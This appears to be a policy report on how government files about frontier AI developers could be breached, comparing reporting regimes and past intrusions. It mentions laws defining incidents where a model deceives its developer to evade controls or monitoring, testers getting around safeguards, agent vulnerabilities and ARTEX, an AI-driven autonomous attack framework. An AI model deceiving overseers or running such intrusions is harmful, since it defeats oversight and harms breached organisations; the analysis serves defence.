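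Other commenters said less about storage. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that supported the rule, suggested an encrypted file-sharing platform in its *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked only that Commerce store the reports securely, without saying how. ITIF did not mention storage.

In *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI*, the law firm Hinckley Allen asked how the government would protect the data from foreign states, especially China. It cited the recent revelations about Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon, two hacking groups that the US government has linked to Beijing. The firm also reported that Commerce had received only 50 comments on the proposal.

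MIRI took the threat seriously too. It expected that "nation-state level actors" might try to get at the most sensitive data, and warned that leaks would be a large security liability for data centres. It proposed three tiers of confidentiality:

- **Highest tier:** algorithmic secrets, the locations of model weights and details of cybersecurity measures.
- **Middle tier:** information that Commerce could share with particular agencies or trusted partners, such as the results of dangerous-capability tests.
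- **Lower tier:** general information that would do little harm if it became public.

This is a sensible way to sort the records, but it would have limited the damage from a breach only if Commerce had also kept the tiers on separate systems.

MIRI also asked Commerce to collect far more information than it had proposed. It wanted companies to describe new training techniques, recent breakthroughs that were not publicly known, security incidents and near-misses, the structure of their teams, and which staff had access to computing hardware. It also wanted details of employees who had recently left, especially those who had handled sensitive information. All of this would be very useful to a spear phisher. MIRI argued that the sensitivity of the data called for strong protection and should not become an excuse for weak oversight. That position is consistent, but it depends on Commerce being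 able to protect the data.

Two other comments proposed changes that would have increased what a thief could steal or the number of places to steal it from. Chaudhry (2024), in *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, asked on behalf of the Future of Life Institute for the raw data from red-team tests, including the inputs and outputs. He had a good reason, since an average can hide a rare but catastrophic result. But the raw data might also contain the exact prompts that had made a model give dangerous answers, and the answers themselves. He did want companies to anonymise their profiles of the testers, which would have kept at least those names out of the reports.

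IAPS, an AI policy think tank, wanted Commerce to share safety- and security-critical information with other bodies. Its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* made the more ambitious suggestion that Commerce could act as a clearing house, sorting reports and passing them on. The recipients might have spotted dangers that Commerce missed, but each would have held another copy that spies could try to steal.

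The industry groups also asked Commerce to collect reports less often, mainly to save companies work. CCIA and SIIA proposed once or twice a year, and the Chamber proposed once a year. Annual reports would also have been less current, and so less useful to a spy. MIRI and Chaudhry, by contrast, wanted companies to report some unexpected developments within about a week, because an official who learns of a dangerous model months late may be unable to do anything about it.

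### Identity checks on cloud customers

A developer can train a large model on rented computers, so a government that watches only chip owners may not know who is using the chips. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that cloud companies check the identity of their largest AI customers, much as banks check people who open accounts. They suggested setting the initial threshold at about the computing used to train the leading models of 2023, such as GPT-4, which would have covered only a handful of models.

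Egan and Heim listed information the provider might have had to collect about these customers, including the company's directors, board members and senior managers. For key personnel and owners, the list also included dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and government identity numbers. The provider would also have recorded the customer's stated purpose for the computing power and watched for usage that did not match it.

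Under Egan and Heim's proposal, cloud providers would have kept most customer records themselves. They would have reported to the government only customers that fitted a "high-risk" profile, such as those with strong links to a country of concern or with unclear funding. A thief in a government system would therefore have found fewer records than under the September rule, though he could have tried to steal them from the cloud companies instead. Egan and Heim's safeguards were mainly meant to protect customer privacy. A provider could estimate a customer's total computing from its bills, without looking at its code or data. Providers could also use cryptographic methods to find customers they had in common without showing each other their full lists.

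In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024), that would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. Providers would also have had to tell Commerce whenever a foreign customer used their services to train a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity. At a minimum, each report would have named the customer and disclosed that the training run existed.

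Feldgoise and Dohmen (2024), two analysts at Georgetown University, thought this might cover most recent language models, since most can write code. They listed the identity data providers would gather: names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, telephone numbers and the IP addresses customers used to access their accounts.

These records would have exposed foreign customers, such as a French developer renting American servers, but not American developers such as OpenAI. A foreign intelligence service might also have wanted the reports for defensive reasons. If it was training a model on American computers rented through a front company, it could have learned from a stolen report that Commerce had noticed the training run.

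A 2021 executive order behind the cloud proposal told Commerce to specify which records the providers must keep securely and how they should limit access by third parties. Feldgoise and Dohmen urged the Bureau to modernise its own computer systems and build a web portal to receive the information.

Feldgoise and Dohmen also advised Commerce to delay the AI training reports until allied countries had adopted matching rules. Allies might object if the US government received information about their companies' models, and developers might move to cloud providers outside the United States to avoid this. Feldgoise and Dohmen were worried about what the US government itself would learn, but a company that feared its information would be stolen from the government would have had the same reason to move.

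### After the order's revocation

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. Commerce had not finalized the rule it proposed in September 2024, so the quarterly reporting never began.

The revocation removed the basis for the cloud proposal's AI training reports, but not for its identity checks. Those were based on the 2021 order, which Trump had signed at the end of his first term and left in force.

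By contrast, Commerce had already collected answers to the survey. Revoking the order did not delete them, and there appears to be no public account of whether Commerce kept, moved or destroyed them. Federal agencies may generally destroy records only under a schedule approved by the National Archives, so Commerce probably held the answers for at least some time afterwards.

If the government still has the companies' answers, some will have lost most of their value. The training plans that companies described in early 2024 are of little use to a spy in late 2026. A description of how a company guards its model weights may stay useful for longer, because rebuilding a security system can take years. A company that has not rebuilt its system would still have reason to care where its answers are.

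## What governments hold on AI companies now

California, New York and Illinois have all passed reporting laws for AI developers since President Biden's 2023 order on AI. These laws require much less than the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024, and less than the European Union requires. An American and a British government institute also test unreleased models by agreement with the developers, and several agencies keep records on chips and data centres.

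Some of what these bodies receive is already public. Developers usually release a system card with each new model, a report on what the model can do, how they tested it and which safeguards they added. A government file helps an intruder only if it contains information that isn't in the system card or the company's other publications.

### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, was the first of the state laws. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) take much of their wording from it. All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning, which is the threshold Commerce had proposed. Developers whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates,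 exceeds $500 million have extra duties.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main office receiving reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| In force from | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
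| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months | Every three months | Every three months |
| Registration of large developers | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |

As of December 2026, California was therefore the only one of the three states where companies already had to report incidents and risks. New York had started to register large developers through a web portal, which opened on 10 November according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). It will also receive incident reports through a secure portal.

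**Incident reports.** All three laws require developers to report a "critical safety incident", which they define as any of the following:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm. The laws define this as a risk of contributing, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage.
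- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour do not count.

If a foreign intelligence service copied a company's weights and ran the model in secret without hurting anyone, the company would probably have nothing to report under these laws. Neither officials nor spies can therefore rely on state files to show which companies have already had their weights stolen.

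An incident report can also be short. It must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain statement of what happened, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model. A company could report that a model evaded monitoring without explaining how the monitoring works.

The shorter deadline in New York and Illinois could still make a report more useful to an intruder, because a company may not fix a weakness within 72 hours that it would fix within 15 days. The RAISE Act also lets DIGIT add reporting duties, including for information gathered after an incident, so DIGIT may require more detail later.

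**Risk summaries.** California, New York and Illinois require large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Summaries are usually due every three months. California lets the company choose another reasonable schedule, but in New York and Illinois the state office must agree to it. New York's quarterly summaries are due within 30 days of the end of each quarter, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

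These summaries are more likely than the rest of the state files to contain unpublished information. A system card describes a model the company is releasing, but a summary may cover one that only employees can use. A thief could learn that the model exists, roughly what it can do and what work the company trusts it with. He could also compare successive quarterly summaries to see when a new model appeared.

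However, none of the three laws sets a minimum length for the summaries or lists what they must contain, and a company's lawyers have good reason to keep them brief. A summary might say that a model could help with a cyberattack and that the company restricts who can use it, without naming those users or describing the network the model runs on.

**Registration.** Large developers must file a disclosure statement with New York and Illinois that lists their business names, principal address and offices in the state. A privately held company must also name everyone who owns at least 5 per cent of it, or did in the past five years. Most of this would be of little help to someone trying to break in, and a determined researcher could probably find much of it elsewhere.

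The more sensitive part lists three people who answer the state's questions and their contact details. Both states will publish the names of registered developers but must withhold these contacts. An intruder who stole them could pose as a state official and write to the right person. That person would probably be on the legal or policy team, whose members are less likely than engineers to have access to model weights.

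Illinois was the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Starting in 2028, an outside auditor will check each large developer every year. The auditor may see unredacted documents, but the company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may forbid copying or note-taking.

The company will send Illinois a redacted version of the audit report and must also publish that version, so an intruder would gain almost nothing by stealing the state's copy. The company keeps the unredacted report. But lawmakers seem to have thought the state might obtain a copy, because they exempted any unredacted copy it holds from public-records requests.

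The report must also list everyone who took part in the audit. If the company publishes the report without redacting their names, an intruder can learn from it who has recently read the company's confidential documents.

### How the states may store and share the reports

California, Illinois and New York all exempt incident reports and risk summaries from public-records requests. California and Illinois must take "all necessary precautions" to protect reports on internal use and limit access to staff with a specific need to know. New York requires "all reasonable precautions" and limits access to staff authorised to know the information. None of the laws sets a technical standard for the computers that store the reports.

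California and Illinois may also create more copies of incident reports by sending them to their governors, legislatures and state agencies, and to the federal government. Before they do, they must "strongly consider" any risk to the company's cybersecurity or to national security. Neither law extends this power to the quarterly risk summaries.

New York's rules are looser. DIGIT may share incident reports and risk summaries with other government bodies, and it may consider the security risks but does not have to. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reported that the state's information technology and homeland security agencies were helping to implement the law. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* described a new research centre at Binghamton University that will test advanced AI systems and work with DIGIT to review companies' safety frameworks. The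 state may not have given any of these bodies the confidential reports, but each could receive them.

If all three laws applied to an incident, the company would report it to California's Office of Emergency Services, New York's DIGIT, the Illinois emergency agency and the Illinois attorney general. Even if none of them shared the report, an intruder could get a copy by breaching any one of the four.

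The attorneys general in California and Illinois may also receive reports from employees who believe their company poses a serious danger or has broken the law. Such a report may identify an unhappy employee who works on the company's most serious risks. Both states exempt these reports, too, from public-records requests.

All three states let a company follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead of the state's, if the state approves that rule. As of December 2026, no general federal reporting rule appears to exist. In California, such a rule could reduce the number of places holding incident reports, because companies could report only to the federal government. New York would still require its own copy, so a federal rule would give spies another place to look for the reports.

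### What companies must publish anyway

The state laws make a good deal of safety information public. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, respond to incidents and protect unreleased weights. New York will require the same from January 2027, and Illinois from 2028. Developers must also publish a transparency report with each new model, and an existing system card can serve as this report.

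Companies may remove details whose disclosure would endanger their trade secrets, their cybersecurity or national security. They must describe the kind of information they removed and keep the full version for five years. The laws do not require them to send that version to the state automatically, so the most useful details about companies' defences generally stay with the companies.

Under the 2024 proposal, Commerce would have collected descriptions of how companies protected their model weights. The largest difference now is that states mostly require companies to publish a general version of this information. An intruder can read that version without breaking into anything, but would learn less from breaking into a state's systems than from breaking into Commerce's under the proposal.

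### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has stricter rules for general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". It presumes such a risk when training uses more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will, so the Commission may hear about a model before its training is finished.

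The Commission's AI Office supervises these developers. They must prepare technical documentation and give it to the Office on request. The documentation covers:

- the model's architecture and number of parameters
- the training methods and the reasons for the main design choices
- the training data, computing power and training time
- the results of tests, including attempts to make the model misbehave.

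Some of this appears in system cards, but the leading American developers generally do not publish the size or architecture of their largest models. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it did not disclose the model's size, architecture, hardware or training method. A thief who obtained the EU documentation might find some of a company's algorithmic secrets clearly explained for officials.

The company provides the documentation only "on request", which reduces the risk because the company can keep it on its own computers until the AI Office asks for it. Under the Commerce proposal, companies would have sent in reports whether or not anyone at the department planned to read them.

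The AI Office receives other documents without having to request them. In July 2025, the Commission published a code of practice that companies can follow to show they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that signed the safety chapter must send the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each new model that poses a systemic risk. The report covers the risks the company found, the safeguards it added and the security measures protecting the model. Companies may publish a shorter version, so the Office's copy can contain details missing from the public one.

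Unlike the American state laws, the code also requires companies to report a theft of model weights that injures no one. A company must make an initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach, including such a theft, within five days of learning of it. This gives European officials a better chance of learning about espionage, but the reports may also describe a weakness that another intruder could use.

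Article 78 of the AI Act covers the confidentiality of all this information. Officials must request only what is strictly necessary, protect it with adequate cybersecurity measures, and delete it as soon as they no longer need it for its original purpose. The three American state laws do not require data minimisation as directly.

On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can now fine developers that fail to supply requested information, and it can demand access to a model, including its source code, for testing. According to Euractiv, developers received requests that month for information about their security practices. A detailed answer could be among the most useful government-held documents for someone planning a break-in, though a list of the security standards a company follows would reveal much less.

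### Government testing bodies

In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The institute was part of the Commerce Department, which renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the science ministry, has also tested models for these companies before release. The testing is voluntary, and the full terms of the agreements do not appear to be public.

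Most of what outsiders know about the information governments hold comes from the companies. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two previously unknown weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites on a person's behalf. An attacker who combined them could have taken control of the computer systems the agent could reach and impersonated its user on other sites. OpenAI said it had fixed both within one business day.

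OpenAI also gave AISI access to unreleased versions of its safeguards against biological misuse, and to "helpful-only" models that comply with any request. AISI returned more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. Anthropic said that in similar work it shared documents on how its safeguards were built and which weaknesses it already knew about.

These reports lose value quickly. A weakness is most useful to an attacker in the days after the tester finds it, while the tester is writing it up and the company is working on a repair. An old report may still help someone looking for similar mistakes in the next model.

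Neither institute appears to have said that it holds the weights of the leading companies' closed models. Testers can usually work through an interface while the model runs on computers the company controls. An intruder who stole a tester's login could perhaps use an unreleased model until the company noticed and cut off access, but would not get a copy of the model.

The institutes publish some of their findings, and companies often include others in their system cards. The published accounts may show that a tester got around a safeguard but leave out the exact prompts. An attacker would want the unpublished report because it may include those prompts. The report would be more useful for misusing the model than for breaking into the company's network.

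### Chips and data centres

The Bureau of Industry and Security collects information on American AI chips that companies want to send abroad. An exporter that needs a licence must tell the Bureau who will receive the chips and what they will use them for. Since 2024, foreign data centres have also been able to apply for advance approval to receive the chips. Applicants must provide information about their customers and their physical and computer security.

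These records mainly concern sites outside the United States. If an American developer trains or runs its models at one of those sites, an intruder could use the records to learn about the security of a building that the developer relies on but may not own. The records would contain little about the developer's data centres in the United States.

The Chip Security Act, a 2025 bill in Congress, is meant to catch smuggling of exported chips. As introduced, it would require a way to verify where each chip is, and exporters would have to tell the Bureau if they learned that someone had moved a chip to an unauthorised place or tampered with it. If the Bureau kept the locations in one database, a thief could use them to map large groups of American chips abroad, but the locations alone would not show which models the chips were running.

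Energy officials collect information about data centres. The EU requires those with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their location, size, energy use and water use to a European database each year. In the United States, the Energy Information Administration has begun with pilot surveys of energy use.

Most of these facts would be of modest value to a thief. A very large data centre is visible in satellite images, and its owner often has to apply publicly for planning permission and a power connection. Precise energy figures could show when a site became busy, which might hint that a training run had started, but an annual total would be too coarse.

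### Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 to speed up scientific research. The plan is to connect the Energy Department's supercomputers with scientific data that the federal government has collected over decades, so researchers can train scientific AI models and build AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. In December 2025, the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

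The Genesis Mission offers companies pooled public data on subjects such as physics and materials. Companies do not have to disclose their training plans or security measures to take part.

The administrative records matter more to an intruder than the scientific data. Trump's order calls for the department to vet people who seek access and to set cybersecurity standards for outside partners. The department may therefore hold company researchers' names, employers and identity details, and a record of what each can use. An intruder could use these records to choose whom to deceive, although a researcher on a physics project may have no access to the company's most valuable models.

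An intruder inside the government's system could also exploit its connection to a company by placing malicious code in a shared file or piece of software and waiting for a company researcher to download it, a method known as a supply-chain compromise. Its success would depend on whether the company opens such files on computers separate from those that store its weights.

### How useful the records would be to an intruder

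The ratings below are judgements about how much more each record would help someone break into a frontier AI company than public sources would. They are based on the assumption that each record contains roughly what the law or agreement calls for. A record rated low could deserve a high rating if the company wrote an unusually frank report.

| Holder | Content | Status in December 2026 | Usefulness | Reason |
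|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Office of Emergency Services | Incident reports | In force | Low | They can be short, and most thefts of weights would not count |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Summaries of risk from internal use | In force | Medium | They may reveal unreleased models and what those models can do |
| New York and Illinois | Company registrations | New York portal open; both required from January 2027 | Low | Apart from the contacts, most details are easy to find elsewhere |
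| New York and Illinois | Incident reports and risk summaries | Adopted; start in January 2027 | Medium | Risk summaries may reveal unreleased models, and early incident reports may describe unfixed weaknesses |
| Illinois | Redacted audit reports | Adopted; start in 2028 | Low | Companies must publish the same version |
| EU AI Office | Technical documentation, model reports, breach reports and answers about security | In force; some documents only on request | High | They may combine a model's design with a description of how the company protects it |
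| CAISI and the UK's AISI | Access to unreleased models and reports of weaknesses | Voluntary agreements in use | Medium | They could help someone misuse a model, but would not usually lead to its weights |
| US Bureau of Industry and Security | Export licences and applications from foreign data centres | In force | Medium | They may describe customers and security at sites that American developers use |
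| US Bureau of Industry and Security | Location checks on exported chips | Proposed | Low | A location does not show which model is running there or how to reach it |
| EU and US energy authorities | Data centres' location, size and energy use | EU database in force; US pilot surveys | Low | Much of this is visible or public, and annual figures are coarse |
| US Energy Department | User accounts and identity checks for the Genesis Mission | Programme under way | Medium | They may identify company researchers and offer an indirect route to their computers |

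## How government record systems have been breached

Intruders have broken into US government systems that held company filings, bank inspections, plant security plans and background checks. No one has publicly confirmed the theft of a government's file on a frontier AI company, so these breaches are the best available guide to how one might happen. The table lists five that began before 2026. The last column is a judgement about how closely the records resembled a government file on an AI company.

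| Breach | Time undetected | Attribution | Known later use | Likeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Personnel Management: background checks (2014–15) | About 11 months | US officials blamed China; no charges over the theft itself | Reported use in identifying American spies, unproven | Medium |
| SEC's EDGAR system: unpublished company filings (2016) | About 5 months | Criminals; prosecutors charged two Ukrainians | Share trading | Medium |
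| Office of the Comptroller of the Currency: emails about banks (2023–25) | About 20 months | None public | None known | High |
| CISA's chemical-security system: site security plans (January 2024) | Up to 3 days | None public | None known; no confirmed theft | Closest |
| US Treasury: staff computers (late 2024) | Start date not disclosed | US government blamed Chinese state-sponsored hackers | None known | Medium |

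### Security plans for chemical plants

In January 2024, an intruder got into the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, a system run by the cybersecurity agency CISA. Any site that held more than a set quantity of certain dangerous chemicals had to report them through this system. CISA used the reports to identify the roughly 3,200 sites that terrorists would most want to attack. Those sites had to submit an assessment of their weaknesses and a plan for guarding against them.

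This closely resembles what the Commerce Department proposed for AI developers later that year. In both schemes, a company that crosses a threshold must report to the government, which asks how the company protects the dangerous thing it holds, and one agency keeps every company's answers. Someone who read a plant's assessment would learn where its managers thought it was weakest. The main difference is that the chemical plans dealt largely with fences, guards and locks, whereas a plan for protecting model weights would deal mostly with computers.

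The intruder came in through an Ivanti Connect Secure appliance, which lets staff reach an internal network from outside. Security specialists call this an edge device because it sits between the network and the internet, where anyone can try to attack it. Ivanti had disclosed two serious flaws in the product on 10 January, and on 19 January CISA ordered federal agencies to take protective steps. The intruder was active on CISA's own device between 23 and 26 January and installed a web shell, a hidden page that accepts commands from outside.

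CISA found no sign that the intruder had got past the device or copied any data. It had encrypted the files and stored the keys where someone with that kind of access could not reach them. It still told companies in June that the intruder might have had access to their plans and assessments, and it classed the breach as a major incident because of the number of people and organisations potentially exposed. A careful intruder can leave few traces, but a large theft is fairly unlikely because the intruder had only a few days on one device, and the files behind it were all encrypted.

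Congress had let the law behind the programme expire in July 2023, so by the time of the breach CISA had been unable to enforce the plans or demand new ones for six months. It still held the existing plans, along with personal details that companies had submitted since 2015 so that workers could be checked against a terrorist watch list.

### Unpublished company information

Companies listed on American stock exchanges file their financial reports through EDGAR, a system run by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They can send a test filing first to check the format, and many include their real results in it. In 2016, hackers exploited a flaw in EDGAR's software to read these test filings before the companies published the results. They also sent SEC staff phishing emails that seemed to come from the agency's own security team.

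In one example given by US prosecutors, a company uploaded a test filing at 3.32 pm on 19 May 2016, and the hackers copied it within six minutes. An accomplice bought about $2.4 million of the company's shares before it announced at 4.02 pm that it expected record earnings. The accomplice sold the shares by the next day for a profit of more than $270,000. According to the SEC, trades made ahead of at least 157 announcements brought a total profit of $4.1 million.

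The SEC found and repaired the software flaw in 2016. It didn't realise until August 2017 that anyone might have traded on the stolen filings, and it told the public the following month. An agency can therefore detect and fix a breach many months before it understands what the intruders wanted.

The EDGAR breach is the only one of the five cases in which later use of the stolen data is well documented, partly because share trades leave records that investigators can search. A spy who used a stolen file to choose which engineer to approach would leave no comparable record.

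One of the hackers had earlier broken into the newswires that distribute companies' press releases, and according to the SEC he turned to EDGAR afterwards. The newswires and the regulator held much the same information at slightly different times. His move is good evidence that thieves who want companies' secrets will try a regulator as well as private firms, at least when they can profit from the secrets within the hour.

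In February 2025, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a Treasury bureau that supervises national banks, learned that someone had been reading its officials' email through a compromised administrator account. Bloomberg reported that the intruder had been in the system since about the middle of 2023 and had access to roughly 150,000 messages. The bureau told Congress that these included highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition, which its examiners use to assess them.

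These emails resemble the part of a company's file that officials write themselves. In an email, a regulator may note which of a company's answers officials doubt and which weakness the company has promised to fix by the summer. Such messages are usually kept in ordinary mailboxes, even when the formal reports are in a better-protected database. After the breach, JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon reduced the information they sent the bureau electronically, according to Bloomberg.

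### Background checks on 21.5 million people

The largest of these thefts happened at the Office of Personnel Management, which then ran background checks for most of the US government. Applicants for a security clearance filled in a form of more than 100 pages about their relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and mental health. The thieves took 5.6 million sets of fingerprints and records on 21.5 million people, including about 1.8 million spouses and others who had never applied for a clearance.

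A 2016 report by the House Oversight Committee's majority staff reconstructed the breach of the Office of Personnel Management. In March 2014, the Department of Homeland Security warned the agency that someone was removing data from its network. The intruder took manuals and other documents about the agency's computer systems. Officials watched him for two months to learn how he worked, then removed him from the network on 27 May.

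They didn't know that a second intruder had already logged in on 7 May with the password of an employee at KeyPoint, a contractor that carried out background checks. The second intruder stole the background files in July and August, more personnel records in December, and the fingerprints in March 2015. The agency discovered the intrusion on 15 April 2015. The House investigators thought the manuals stolen earlier would have helped an attacker find the background files, so the theft of technical documents may have made a much more serious theft easier.

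In 2015, James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, called China the leading suspect in the theft of records from the Office of Personnel Management, and later officials blamed China outright. China said that criminals were responsible and that it had arrested some of them. The United States has never charged anyone with the theft itself.

There is some evidence that China used the files. The Washington Post reported in 2015 that the CIA had pulled officers out of the embassy in Beijing as a precaution. Chinese intelligence could have compared the stolen list of people cleared by the State Department with the embassy's staff and suspected anyone not on the list of being a spy. Foreign Policy reported in 2020 that former American officials believed China had used this and other stolen data to identify CIA officers in Africa and Europe. The officials were unnamed, and China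 had several other large collections of stolen data to draw on.

A company file would contain far less about each person than a background check does, but an intelligence service could use it in a similar way, by matching names in the file with information from elsewhere. The two kinds of record would also cover some of the same people, because AI company employees who work on classified government contracts must go through the same sort of background check.

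### The Treasury's supplier

On 8 December 2024, the software company BeyondTrust told the Treasury that hackers had stolen one of its digital keys. The Treasury's technical support staff used BeyondTrust's service to control and fix colleagues' computers remotely, and the key let the hackers do much the same. In a letter to Congress, the Treasury said the hackers had accessed several workstations and some unclassified documents, and it blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group. China called the accusation groundless.

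Bloomberg later reported that the hackers had gone beyond "several workstations" and reached more than 400 computers and over 3,000 files. According to Greig (2026), in *Treasury's FinCEN takes systems offline after cybersecurity incident*, the computers included those used by Janet Yellen, then the Treasury secretary, and her deputy. In January 2025, the Treasury sanctioned Yin Kecheng, a hacker in Shanghai whom it linked to the breach and to China's Ministry of State Security.

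CNN reported that the hackers had also reached the office that supports the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases of American companies for national security risks. Companies send the committee confidential details of their owners, technology, customers and government contracts. In September 2024, the AI chip maker Cerebras disclosed that the committee was reviewing an investment in it by G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi. The committee was therefore handling information about at least one company in the AI industry around the time of the breach, though nobody has reported that the hackers took the Cerebras file.

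The hackers used BeyondTrust's key to get into computers that Treasury officials used to read and write documents, so they did not need to break into a database. An AI regulator could lose records in the same way even if its own database had no flaws.

### The intrusions of November 2026

Intrusions into four parts of the US government became public between 19 and 24 November 2026. The records involved resembled a company file less than the chemical plans did, and the public knows much less about what happened.

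Security staff at the US Agriculture Department found an intrusion and reset every database password, which disrupted the systems that handle farm loans and aid, according to Hindustan Times' *US agriculture department hit by cyber breach*. One of the affected systems was a tool for paying farmers, a source told ABC News (*USDA hit with cyberattack*, 2026). DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) reported in *USDA grapples with security breach as IT staff take multiple systems offline* that it was not clear who had carried out the intrusion or whether they had taken data.

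**FBI.** Someone breached the FBI's National Crime Information Center, a database that police forces across the country use to share information. Business Today's *FBI crime database suffers hacking incident in second major intrusion this year* reports that it holds arrest warrants, criminal histories, background checks and records of missing people. *FBI reportedly facing second data breach involving National Crime Information Center* (Greig, 2026) cites sources who dated the attack to 19 November. The FBI did not comment. President Trump said he had been briefed and called the attack "not good".

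An earlier FBI breach is probably more instructive for a spy interested in AI companies. In September 2026, a criminal group called ShinyHunters broke into the bureau's recruitment website and took personal data on thousands of current and former employees. Business Today reported that the FBI blamed an unnamed contractor. Even a seemingly minor system such as a recruitment site can hold much of what an attacker needs to write to an organisation's staff.

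Intruders got into an unclassified system that the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence use to analyse public information such as news, social media and satellite images. WPXI's *Hackers breach CIA’s unclassified computer system* (2026) reported that the breach also affected the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. The breach reportedly took place several weeks before it became public on 24 November, according to IBTimes UK's *CIA Hack Exposes System Used by US Spies To Track Social Media*. Starks (2026) reported in *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI* that a source said the exposure was limited and involved no classified information.

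Much of the data in the system was public, but the analysts' use of it was secret. Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress told Starks that an adversary who could see analysts' searches would learn American intelligence priorities and blind spots. No one has confirmed that the intruders saw any searches. An AI regulator's system would have the same problem, since officials' searches and follow-up questions could show which company they were worried about and why, even if every document they read was on the company's website.

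**FinCEN.** The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) announced that someone had gained access to "a limited subset of its systems". Of the four, FinCEN is the most like an AI reporting regime, because the law requires banks to report suspicious transactions to it, and it also keeps a register of companies' true owners. According to Greig, investigators had found no evidence that either database had been breached. Otto (2026) reported in *FinCEN investigates cybersecurity incident, takes systems offline* that FinCEN kept its filing website open and extended deadlines for firms affected by the outages.

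Computer failures also hit banks, airlines and Microsoft that month. Officials blamed several of these failures on technical problems and did not think cyberattacks were involved, according to Backus and Miller (2026) in *CIA hacked in cybersecurity breech*. An outage is therefore poor evidence of a break-in unless the agency confirms the break-in.

### ARTEX and the question of who did it

News reports linked the CIA, FBI and Agriculture Department intrusions to ARTEX, a free program that uses AI to carry out most steps of a cyberattack. A Chinese engineer released it in July 2026 and said it was for authorised security testing, in which an organisation pays someone to attack its own systems. The user states a goal in ordinary language, and ARTEX passes it to a commercial or open AI model. Software agents run by the model look for weaknesses, try to exploit them, and copy data out.

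On 13 November, six days before the reported attack on its crime database, the FBI published a warning about ARTEX. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), some intruders using the program went from choosing a target to holding privileged access (the powers of a system administrator) in under three hours. They attacked government bodies as well as banks, defence firms and chip companies. The developer withdrew the program in October, but copies were still circulating, and researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet.

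The intruder who stole the background checks logged in on 7 May 2014 and began removing them in July, so an agency that reviewed its logs once a month might still have caught him in time. A monthly review would probably be too late to stop an intruder who needs three hours. The FBI did note that ARTEX produces a great deal of unusual traffic, which should trigger alarms, but someone has to be there to respond to them.

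CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert dated 30 November, said the agency had responded to "numerous incidents" involving ARTEX and similar programs. The victims included federal civilian agencies and state and local governments. State governments matter here because California, New York and Illinois will all hold records on AI companies. *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reported that a CISA spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies had been hit. CISA also said these programs use familiar techniques against familiar weaknesses, and that the change is in speed and scale.

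An intruder's use of ARTEX reveals almost nothing about who they are, because spies and criminals from any country could download it. The nationality of its author does not help identify them either. Nor does the FBI's finding that attackers most often ran it on Chinese AI models, since these are cheap and place few limits on its use. Microsoft has linked ARTEX to a China-aligned group that attacked hundreds of organisations, but Gulf News' *AI-powered cyberattacks suspected in breaches of CIA, FBI, and Agriculture systems* pointed out that this does not establish that the same group broke into the US agencies.

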